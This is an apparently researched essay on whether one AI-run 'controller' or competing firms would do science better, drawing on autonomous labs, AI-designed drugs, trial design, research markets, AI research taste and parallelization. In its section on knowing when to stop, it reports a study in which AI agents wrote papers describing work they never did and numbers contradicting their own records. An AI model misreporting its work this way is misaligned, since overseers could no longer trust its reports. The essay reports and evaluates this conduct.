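A controller could also use AI to simulate customers. Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent*, gave language models 57 surveys about personal care products that a large manufacturer had already given to people. The agreement between the models' answers and the people's was about 90% of what one would expect between two surveys of real people. This doesn't show that models can judge a new kind of product. A model can learn people's tastes in toothpaste from the many things they have written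 about it, but nobody has written about using a product that doesn't exist yet. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) found in *Using LLMs for Market Research* that training a model on earlier surveys improved its answers about new features of familiar products but not about new product categories.

Even a perfect simulation of a survey would repeat the survey's mistakes. Accurate copies of the people Sony surveyed would have rejected the Walkman too. Simulated customers could help a controller choose between two flavors of toothpaste, but it would still need to sell some Walkmans or office copiers to find out whether people wanted them.

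### A laboratory that tests 36,000 recipes

A self-driving laboratory can work as a closed loop, with software using the measurements from each batch of experiments to help choose the next. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes one that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks set up. The companies used it to look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells, from the contents of broken-up bacteria, DNA and other chemicals.

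OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures, 78 at a time, for plates with 384 tiny wells. It assigned each mixture to four wells to show how much the results varied by chance. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, for example because a volume was too small. Robots then filled the wells, left the reactions for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next round.

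In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by a team at Stanford University. Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had serious design errors. One exceeded the permitted volume, and the other contained nothing but two sugars because of a mistake in converting units. The OpenAI researcher Joy Jiao told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*) that GPT-5 had once tried to fit in so many chemicals that it set the amount of water to a negative number.

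People wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract halfway through. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the Stanford team's paper. The results then improved sharply, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed. GPT-5 had suggested some of the Stanford team's key ingredients before it saw the paper. Still, the automated laboratory beat the Stanford team's record with some help from that team's published research, and a central controller without rivals would not have had that help.

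Waiting for reactions to finish in all six rounds took only about five days of the six months. Better organization could probably have saved much of the rest. But Smith and colleagues report that most of the cost of such experiments comes from chemicals and disposable equipment, not staff, so replacing people with robots would leave most of the cost in place.

A mixture's yield in the wells also didn't reliably predict its yield in other containers or with other proteins. The cheapest mixture produced about ten times as much protein per liter in small tubes as in the wells, probably because it got more oxygen there. When the researchers used another of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see on a standard test. A company that wanted to make a particular protein in a factory would have to do more experiments.

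### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials, such as ingredients for batteries. Robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But it stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and the system alerts a graduate student, who may try to fix the problem remotely.

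In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the X-ray patterns identified them. The patterns can look very similar when the same atoms are arranged slightly differently.

In a later *Author Correction* to the A-Lab paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one material because it had been included in the system's training data by mistake. They also checked the X-ray patterns of the remaining 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the other four inconclusive.

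The robots had therefore made most of the materials the team said they had, and the more serious problem was the claim that the materials were new. If 10% of a laboratory's results are uncertain, making 1,000 materials a year adds 100 uncertain results to the record, and a faster laboratory would add more. Outsiders noticed the problem in this case because the team had published its data. A controller that kept its data secret would need its own skeptics, free to show when the people running the laboratory are wrong.

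### The best laboratories of 2026

Running many kinds of instrument together is harder than repeating one type of experiment. AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, first described the system, and *Nature* published the research in November 2026.

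A user types a request to AutoDNA in ordinary language. A central planning agent then assigns parts of the job to other agents, which search the literature, choose chemicals, design the experiment and write code for the instruments. AutoDNA runs the code in a simulation before using the real equipment. Once, the simulation showed that the code would have measured a sample before its container was in the machine.

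In its longest reported run, AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and recovered it exactly. The run took 11,382 steps over 203.5 hours, or more than eight days. People mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them, according to the Chinese news service NetEase Technology (2026). AutoDNA also improved a method of building DNA one letter at a time until each letter was added successfully 97.8% of the time on average, which matches the best published results by human experts. At that rate, only about 11% of 100-letter strands would be complete.

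Google has built a similar system for designing and testing molecules. In one experiment it identified a molecule as better, but a control test showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Zhang Mengran (2026), in *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Google describes the system as a research prototype and that scientists still review its designs and supervise the robots.

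Other robots are much less capable, or have only projected results. R&D World reports that the physical robot in the AutoLabs system could fully carry out only two of five test experiments. Brass, Veeramani and colleagues estimate in *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (2026) that their robot could run up to 12 times as many reactions a week as a human chemist. A factor of about four would come from working all 168 hours of the week instead of the usual 40 or so, and most of the rest from using several reactors at once.

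Automated laboratories also suit some sciences much better than others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that experiments involving animals are much harder to automate. Zou has also argued that instruments need a standard way to communicate with AI agents, because otherwise every new laboratory will need custom engineering. A controller could impose such a standard on all its laboratories at once. Rivals could also agree on one, as many industries do, but that might take longer.

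The start-up Capable, which does everything itself, says it can go from designing a drug to having experimental data in 24 hours. According to Blekhman, AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. The others include rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. A single owner can shorten the delays between these steps without controlling the whole industry.

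### AI-designed drugs in trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers mainly check its safety and dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works, and in phase 3, they test it on many more patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment.

AI-designed drugs have succeeded at well above the usual rate in phase 1 trials and at about the usual rate in phase 2. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted the trials that companies had completed by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, and in phase 2, four of ten did. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The results fit the idea that AI is better at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties than at choosing which biological process to target,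 but they don't prove it.

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a more recent test of both abilities. AI helped choose the protein to target and design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. In a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, so only a larger trial can show how well the drug works.

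Takeda announced in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials. The drug's designers relied heavily on machine learning and on simulations of how tightly molecules attach to their target, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed. Either way, simulation helped find a drug that worked in patients. Isomorphic Labs, which has far more advanced models, was still preparing for its first trials in November 2026.

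### Why trials take years

Earlier improvements in drug design did not make drugs cheaper to develop. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the cost of developing an approved drug, adjusted for inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. This pattern is called Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backward, because drug costs rose while computer chips rapidly improved. The trend may have ended, though. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per dollar had stopped falling around 2010.

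Costs have risen partly because new drugs have to compete with effective existing ones. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial, and a new drug would cut this to 10%. By a standard statistical formula, a trial needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an existing drug has already cut the rate to 12%, a trial needs about 3,800 in each group to have the same chance of showing that the new one is better.

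These patients are often hard to find, and recruiting too few can delay or end a trial. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make this worse by designing drugs for smaller groups. If a drug suits only 1% of patients and the trial needs 400, doctors may have to examine 40,000. AI can help by searching medical records for suitable patients, but it can't persuade all of them to take part.

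Some of the delay is biological. A drug that prevents dementia over ten years may show no benefit in the first six months, and a side effect may take just as long to appear. Researchers can shorten some trials by enrolling more patients. If they need to observe 300 heart attacks and 2% of patients have one each year, they can follow 5,000 patients for three years or 15,000 for one. The shorter trial would miss any effect that appeared only in the second or third year.

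Ethics also limits medical trials, because researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are unsure which is better. A hospital cannot try 50 heart drugs on its patients the way a website can try 50 designs on its visitors in an afternoon.

Central coordination can nevertheless make trials much faster. In March 2020 British researchers began the RECOVERY trial, which tested several COVID-19 treatments in hospitals across the National Health Service. By mid-June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. They could do this quickly partly because they had thousands of patients and the main outcome was whether a patient died within 28 days. Trials for most chronic diseases take longer to produce results.

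RECOVERY also tested several treatments against a shared group of patients who received ordinary care. If five companies each test one drug, with 200 patients on the drug and 200 in a comparison group, they need 2,000 patients in total. One trial of all five drugs with a shared comparison group of 200 needs 1,200. A controller could run every trial this way. Rivals can share trials too, but they first have to agree on whom to include, what to measure and when to stop.

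### Who should get the next test?

Somebody has to decide which ideas the laboratories test first. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a market in which AI agents and human scientists trade ideas, data and laboratory time.

In one proposed scheme, an agent with a new idea first registers it so that it can later prove where the idea came from. Other agents act as critics and stake credits on whether the idea will work. A laboratory can then buy the right to test the most promising ideas, and if a test succeeds, the idea's originator automatically receives a payment. Organizations could specialize in either having ideas or testing them.

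Ordinary auctions can work badly for laboratory time because an experiment often needs several things at once. An agent might win an hour on an instrument but fail to get the chemicals it wanted to examine. The researchers therefore suggest letting agents bid on packages. Suppose one agent offers 100 credits for a furnace and a scanner together but has no use for either alone. Another offers 60 for the scanner, and a third offers 30 for the furnace. The package wins because 100 is more than the other two bids combined, and the first agent never risks spending credits on equipment it cannot use.

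The market would also sell the results of failed experiments, so that others could avoid repeating them. These results are hard to sell because buyers can't judge their value without seeing them, and no longer need to pay once they have. One proposed solution is a registry that stores a coded fingerprint of every experiment. An agent could learn that someone had tried something similar, then pay to find out what happened. But people might run pointless experiments to sell the failures, or report false failures to mislead their rivals. The researchers suggest that sellers put down a deposit and lose it if an audit finds that they cheated.

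A controller could do without most of this machinery. It could put all its results, including failures, in one database that every team could search. It could also allocate equipment directly. When several users submit experiments to AutoDNA at once, the system checks which instruments are free and finds substitutes for busy ones. This cut the total time for running several experiments together to about a third.

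Scheduling is harder when there isn't enough capacity for everything and somebody has to compare the value of different experiments. A controller could use internal prices for this. Suppose a battery team expects a ten-day furnace experiment to be worth $50,000, while a magnet team expects $16,000 from a two-day one. Each day on the furnace is then worth $5,000 to the battery team and $8,000 to the magnet team. If the controller charges both teams $6,000 a day from their budgets, only the magnet team will book it.

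NASA tried something like this in the 1990s with the scientific instruments for its Cassini mission to Saturn. Each instrument team received an allowance of money, weight, electric power and data transmission, which it could trade with other teams. Randii Wessen and David Porter, who worked on the system, reported that the instruments' total cost grew by less than 1% and their weight fell by 7%. There was no identical mission without trading to compare these results with, but the case shows that a single organization can use a market internally.

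Internal prices are only as good as the estimates behind them, and a team that wants the furnace has a reason to exaggerate its experiment's value. A controller can discourage this by giving larger budgets to teams whose past predictions came true, much as the proposed market would reward accurate critics. But this favors teams with quick results, and a team working on a 20-year project would have few results after ten years.

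Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their market has the same weakness. It would favor research with quick commercial results over basic science, and research on diseases of rich countries over research on those of poor ones. They propose correcting this with public computing resources, rewards for ideas whose value becomes clear much later, and promises to buy treatments for neglected diseases. A government controller could pay for such research directly, if its officials wanted to.

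The two systems differ more in where the money comes from. Under a controller, every team's budget ultimately comes from the same source. So if the controller thinks a team's idea is worthless, as most funders thought Carlson's was, that team cannot bid for a test at any internal price. A controller can set up independent funds with the right to back ideas it dislikes, but it can also close them when money is short.

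Competitors in a market of this kind don't each need to own a laboratory. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo's robots without buying the company, and drug developers already hire outside firms to run experiments and trials. Google DeepMind urges governments to open public laboratories to researchers who want to test AI's predictions, and reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million toward a network of automated facilities. If rivals can rent laboratories by the hour, a controller gains little from owning all the equipment.

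A controller would have a greater advantage where patients are the scarce resource. If only 500 people have a rare disease and two companies run competing trials that need 400 patients each, they may recruit 250 each and learn nothing reliable. A controller could run one trial large enough to give a reliable result, but it would have to choose the right drug to test.

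## Can AI judge which problems are worth pursuing?

When there are more ideas than can be tested, choosing well among them takes research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Researchers have begun to test its component abilities separately: predicting which experiment will work, ranking ideas by their later impact, choosing a new question, and knowing when to stop. AI now matches or beats experts at some kinds of prediction and at designing experiments for a given problem. There is much less evidence that it can choose the problem or recognize a dead end.

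### Predicting which experiment will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models and human experts could predict which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and let it search the literature. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained model picked the better idea 29 times. Panels of five experts, voting by majority, picked it 22 times, which is no better than chance. The seven-pair difference is small, but the trained model also picked correctly in 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt. Models without the training did no better than chance.

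AI has also beaten experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that models were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the experts.

Scores are much lower when the test doesn't offer two answers to choose from. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, sometimes as a number or in their own words. Models from 2025 and earlier got 14% to 26% right, and experts got about 20%. But the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome was easy to predict, and about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict it without doing the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time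 however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' confidence, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

Newer models can estimate how much a change will help, at least in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran 288 AI-proposed changes to machine learning programs and asked five models to predict the effects. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the program's score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49).

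Under simple statistical assumptions, when a model ranks many ideas, the gain from its first choice is on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for the weakest of the five models. A laboratory that could run only one experiment would do far better by testing a model's first choice than by picking an idea at random. However, accuracy varied a great deal between tasks.

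### Designing a series of experiments

Research usually involves a series of experiments, each depending on the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts machine learning problems to solve with 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The participants only described the experiments they wanted. A separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results, so programming skill made little difference.

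Averaged across the problems, Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempt at each. It was about 2.3 times as efficient (plausibly anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 each on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions.

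The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure.

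### Ranking ideas by their later impact

A controller would also want to know which research will matter in ten years. Citations offer a rough measure, because researchers cite the work they build on. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The model was right for 83% of pairs from 2025, after its training data ended. No people took the test for comparison. Citations also measure how much attention other researchers give an idea, and an idea ahead of its time may get very little.

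People still seem to be better than AI models at judging proposals for research that nobody has done. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored proposals that an AI had written. At first they agreed with each other only about 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice in these pairs about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others did little better or worse than guessing.

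This test shows whether AI shares the experts' opinions, but those opinions may be wrong. The best way to check them is to carry out the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI system. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

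| Overall score (1 to 10) | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 19 human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Experts had rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones, but the AI ideas lost their lead once people tried them. The final difference in favor of the human ideas could easily be due to chance. The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so current models may do better. In most cases, the scores experts gave an idea beforehand were only weakly related to how well the project turned out, and this finding is probably more lasting. Evidence from industrial laboratories would help, but the widely cited paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in a materials laboratory cannot be used because MIT has disowned it.

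### Choosing a new question

In all these tests, someone else had supplied the problem or the ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) instead let six AI models choose their own questions. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments inspired by them. Another AI ran the experiments, whether or not the proposing model had recommended them, and three AI auditors judged the results.

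The auditors and other AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and only about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. The models were also poor at choosing among their own ideas. A model's favorite was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Picking the first experiment the model wrote down worked about as well. The study did not compare the models with human researchers, who also spend much of their time on obvious next steps.

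Other tests compare AI's choices with those of human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that more than 90,000 AI proposals fell well short of matching what research communities were pursuing. The models were better at finding a community's general directions than at turning them into the specific approaches people went on to try. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models often showed a consistent preference for directions other than the ones a paper's authors had recommended. Neither result proves that the AI was wrong, since a test of this kind would also have given Carlson a low score for ignoring ordinary photography.

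Kanke also cites a METR report covering four leading AI companies in early 2026. It found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Knowing when to stop

Researchers also have to recognize when an approach is failing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, plus money for computing. The two papers' authors then graded the results.

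The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors who graded their two papers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up too soon on their most ambitious goals, dropping them within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They then spent too long on weaker approaches, which they kept to the end. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have favored their own methods, but a different AI model made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests.

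A larger test had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to suggest 15 follow-ups to their own research and say what a successful paper would have to establish. Nine AI agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the scientists' conditions. An AI judge found 114 of the papers dishonest, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the honesty check, but it was also the judge.

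An Anthropic study suggests that AI's judgment in research is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people chose badly, so this doesn't show that AI has better judgment than people overall.

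A controller could limit the damage by setting deadlines or having a separate team review each project. Independent investors do something similar when they stop funding a company, and they have the advantage of not having approved the project.

### Why choosing the problem may stay hard to automate

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) argues that the difficulty comes from how developers build AI scientists, so larger models alone will not solve it. The paper focuses on the natural sciences and excludes mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer.

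One of their concerns is that easily measured goals crowd out more important ones. Their main example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in batteries. An AI can look for materials that conduct lithium ions well, because conductivity is a single number. But a useful material also has to remain stable where it touches the rest of the battery, and a factory has to be able to make it. Somebody has to decide which of these problems is holding the field back. An AI told to maximize conductivity works from that person's decision, even if it was a mistake.

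Another problem is that scientists rarely publish failed attempts. If several laboratories had tried a promising material and given up on it without publishing, an AI that had learned only from journals might recommend it to all of them again. It would also have read few accounts of researchers realizing they were wrong, which may partly explain why AI agents are bad at giving up on approaches that aren't working.

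Published work is also biased toward established ideas. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a pattern with five-fold symmetry in a crystal, which was impossible under the accepted theory. Bisht and colleagues think an AI trained on the literature would probably have dismissed the observation. Human scientists share this weakness, and many were hostile to the finding for years. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

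A different argument, made by Tan (2025) in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, is that no amount of data can settle which problems are important, because people decide what is worth knowing according to their own needs and values. Tan adds that an AI cannot be held accountable for the choice. His group has built a website where scientists select among AI-generated ideas, so he has an interest in this view. Even if he is right, people would have to set the goals but not necessarily choose the projects. A government could decide that it wants fewer children to die of malaria and leave an AI to work out whether to study vaccines, drugs or mosquitoes.

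### Learning from failed experiments

AI can learn from sources other than journals. Bisht and colleagues themselves mention a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished records of failed attempts to make crystals. The model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

AI scientists can also produce such records themselves. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) added an adviser to an AI agent that does machine learning research. The adviser looks at earlier results, runs small pilot experiments and predicts which of the agent's ideas is the most promising. With the adviser, the agent did as well in about 15 hours as it had in 24 hours without it.

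Anthropic suggests that AI may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that good taste matters less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This may well be true of AI research, but it is less convincing for a new type of product, for which there may be nothing to scale up yet.

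A controller could train its models on records of failures from every laboratory it owned, while each rival would usually have only its own. But these records are more useful when results arrive quickly. A system can learn from 1,000 machine learning experiments within a week of choosing them, but it may take ten years to find out whether it chose the right ten drug programs.

### How far should researchers venture?

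People still choose most research questions, but AI affects which ones they choose. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6% as AI spread. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, drawing biologists toward unfamiliar proteins.

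A mathematical model by the economist Joshua Gans suggests how both could happen. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, imagines all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. Research has answered some of them, and people can estimate the answers in between. If two known answers are a distance X apart, the uncertainty (variance) about a question at a distance d from the nearer one is:

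σ² = d(X − d)/X

Suppose that doctors know the effects of a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, so X is 40. The uncertainty is 7.5 at 20 mg and reaches its maximum of 10 at 30 mg, halfway between the known doses. Beyond 50 mg there is no known dose on the other side, so the uncertainty grows with distance and reaches 50 at 100 mg. People act on an estimate only if its uncertainty is low enough.

Scientists in the model choose how far from existing knowledge to work. A distant discovery can be more valuable, but it is harder to make. AI cannot make discoveries in this model, but it can perfectly fill in the answers between two known points if the points are close enough together.

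The main result is that better AI can first make research less adventurous and then more so. In an invented example, a scientist without AI would test a dose 60 mg above the highest already tested. If AI can fill gaps of only 10 mg, she ignores it. If it can fill gaps of 40 mg, she may test a dose only 40 mg higher, because AI can then supply every answer in between. If it can fill gaps of 80 mg, she goes further than she would have without it. Gans calls the resulting discoveries "stepping stones", each separated from the last by the widest gap AI can fill.

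In the model, independent scientists without AI don't venture as far as would be best for society, so a well-meaning controller could improve on their choices by ordering bolder research. But once AI can bridge a longer distance than that controller would have chosen without AI, independent scientists choose the best distance on their own, and the controller loses this advantage. The model assumes that only people make discoveries, though, which is no longer true in mathematics and may soon be untrue in other fields.

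### What a single ranking would miss

Carlson's copier survived many rejections because it needed only one willing funder. Under a central controller, a single ranking of ideas may decide what every laboratory works on, in which case nobody works on an idea that is ranked too low.

The ranking could be very good on average and still have this effect. Suppose it is right about 95% of ideas, but most of its mistakes concern ideas that contradict the textbooks. The controller would then fund almost no research like Shechtman's. Learning from outcomes would not correct these mistakes, because untested ideas have no outcomes.

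A controller could look for good ideas it had wrongly rejected by testing some of its rejects at random. If 1% of them were good and it tested 100, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. That might cost very little for computer programs, but 100 random drug trials would not be feasible. The controller would also have to keep funding a project it had ranked as worthless.

Rivals do not avoid the problem if they all ask the same AI model to rank their ideas, because they will tend to reject the same ones. They might do better with models from different companies. Kanke found that models from the same company ranked experiments more similarly than models from different companies did. The models also had different strengths. Two OpenAI models proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, while the AI reviewers more often recommended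 a larger study for ideas from two Anthropic models.

A controller could consult all of these models too, but when they disagreed it would need a rule for choosing between them, whereas rival firms can each follow a different one. Disagreements about values pose the same problem. If a controller considers a disease unimportant, its patients have nobody else to turn to. Companies in a market also neglect patients who cannot pay, but a charity or a government can fund the research without the companies' permission.

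## Would many AI copies under one controller search as well as many rivals?

A controller could run thousands or millions of copies of its best AI researcher. The extra copies would achieve little if they had nothing useful to do, or if they all overlooked the same ideas. Rivals with the same AI could have both problems too. The comparison therefore depends on whether one controller or many rivals would be better at getting many AI researchers to try different things.

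### How many researchers can work at once?

More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. This is called parallelization. A factory can double its output by doubling its workers and machines, because the new workers can do exactly what the old ones do. But a second research team that does exactly what the first one does adds almost nothing, because each discovery only has to be made once.

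Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that limits on parallelization could hold back progress even when AI does all the research. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Another example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

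Research on AI itself has similar limits. Training a model takes a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Extra chips allow more training runs at once, but they can shorten a single run only so far. The researchers also have to make plans that don't overlap and learn from one another's results. They can't try every possible model, either. A model with ten trillion internal settings, each limited to 0 or 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far more than anyone could store.

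Suppose the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers doing useful work. A hundred times as many researchers would then make research ten times as fast, if all of them had useful work to do. But if only 25 times as many could work usefully at once, research would be five times as fast, and the rest would be waiting or repeating others' work.

A limit like this reduces the advantage of size. If four rivals divided the controller's computing power equally, each would have 25 times as many researchers as before, and its research would be five times as fast, the same as the controller's. The controller could put its other researchers on different approaches to the same problem, but it would then be running four research programs, much as the rivals do. It would have an advantage over the rivals only if its programs overlapped less than theirs did.

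AI copies under one controller might well duplicate less work than rivals would. If 100 researchers each picked one of 100 equally promising projects at random, they would leave about 37 untouched. A controller could cover all 100 by assigning one researcher to each. Rivals that keep their plans secret can't divide the projects so neatly. Tomašev and colleagues say AI scientists in different institutions will need ways to coordinate, partly to avoid redundant work and keep projects diverse. They write that most of today's systems are individual agents or rigidly organized teams run by a single organization.

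Trammell also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same training and information, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of education. This could produce a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work usefully together. After that, raising the number further would itself be a research problem.

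### Three ways the limit could change

In the simplest models of automated AI research, better AI provides more AI researchers, who then produce even better AI. Trammell considers three ways parallelization could affect this process.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, researchers always have enough to do, and research accelerates as the simple models predict. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers grows, but faster than AI technology as a whole, research still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating indefinitely.

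How far a lead in AI research could compound depends partly on which case applies, but Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with the same deadline. Researchers could then see at what size the groups begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much improved coordination tools help.

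The number of AI researchers might also matter less than how good each one is. For instance, AI models can improve their research taste much faster than people can, which would speed up research without dividing it further. Rivals with the same AI would benefit just as much.

### Why several firms may all try the same thing

*If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) argues that many small firms can try fewer approaches than a few large ones, because a firm that can afford only one experiment has good reason to choose the most popular approach.

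Suppose there are two possible approaches to treating a disease, A and B, and the market for a successful drug is worth $100 million. Approach A has a 50% chance of being sound, and B has a 40% chance. If an approach is sound, each drug based on it has a 50% chance of working. A single attempt therefore has a 25% chance of success with A and a 20% chance with B.

One firm is already trying A, and another is deciding what to do. If both firms succeed, each has an even chance of winning the market. Before costs, the newcomer can expect to earn $18.75 million from A or $17.5 million from B, so it also chooses A. Part of that $18.75 million would otherwise have gone to the other firm, and that part doesn't benefit patients.

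Now suppose one firm runs both experiments. A second success is worth nothing extra to this firm, so it wants the best chance of at least one. Two attempts at A would give it a 37.5% chance, because both would fail if A were unsound. One attempt at each approach gives it 40%. The firm therefore tries both approaches, and patients are slightly more likely to get a drug.

With many other numbers, the two arrangements would lead to the same choices. The difference also shrinks if successful rivals would compete away each other's profits, since each firm then has more reason to choose an approach that others are not trying. Arora and colleagues' argument also applies only when experiments are expensive. If they are cheap, as in much software development, every firm can try several approaches. Automated research could therefore remove this disadvantage of rivalry in computing but not in drug development.

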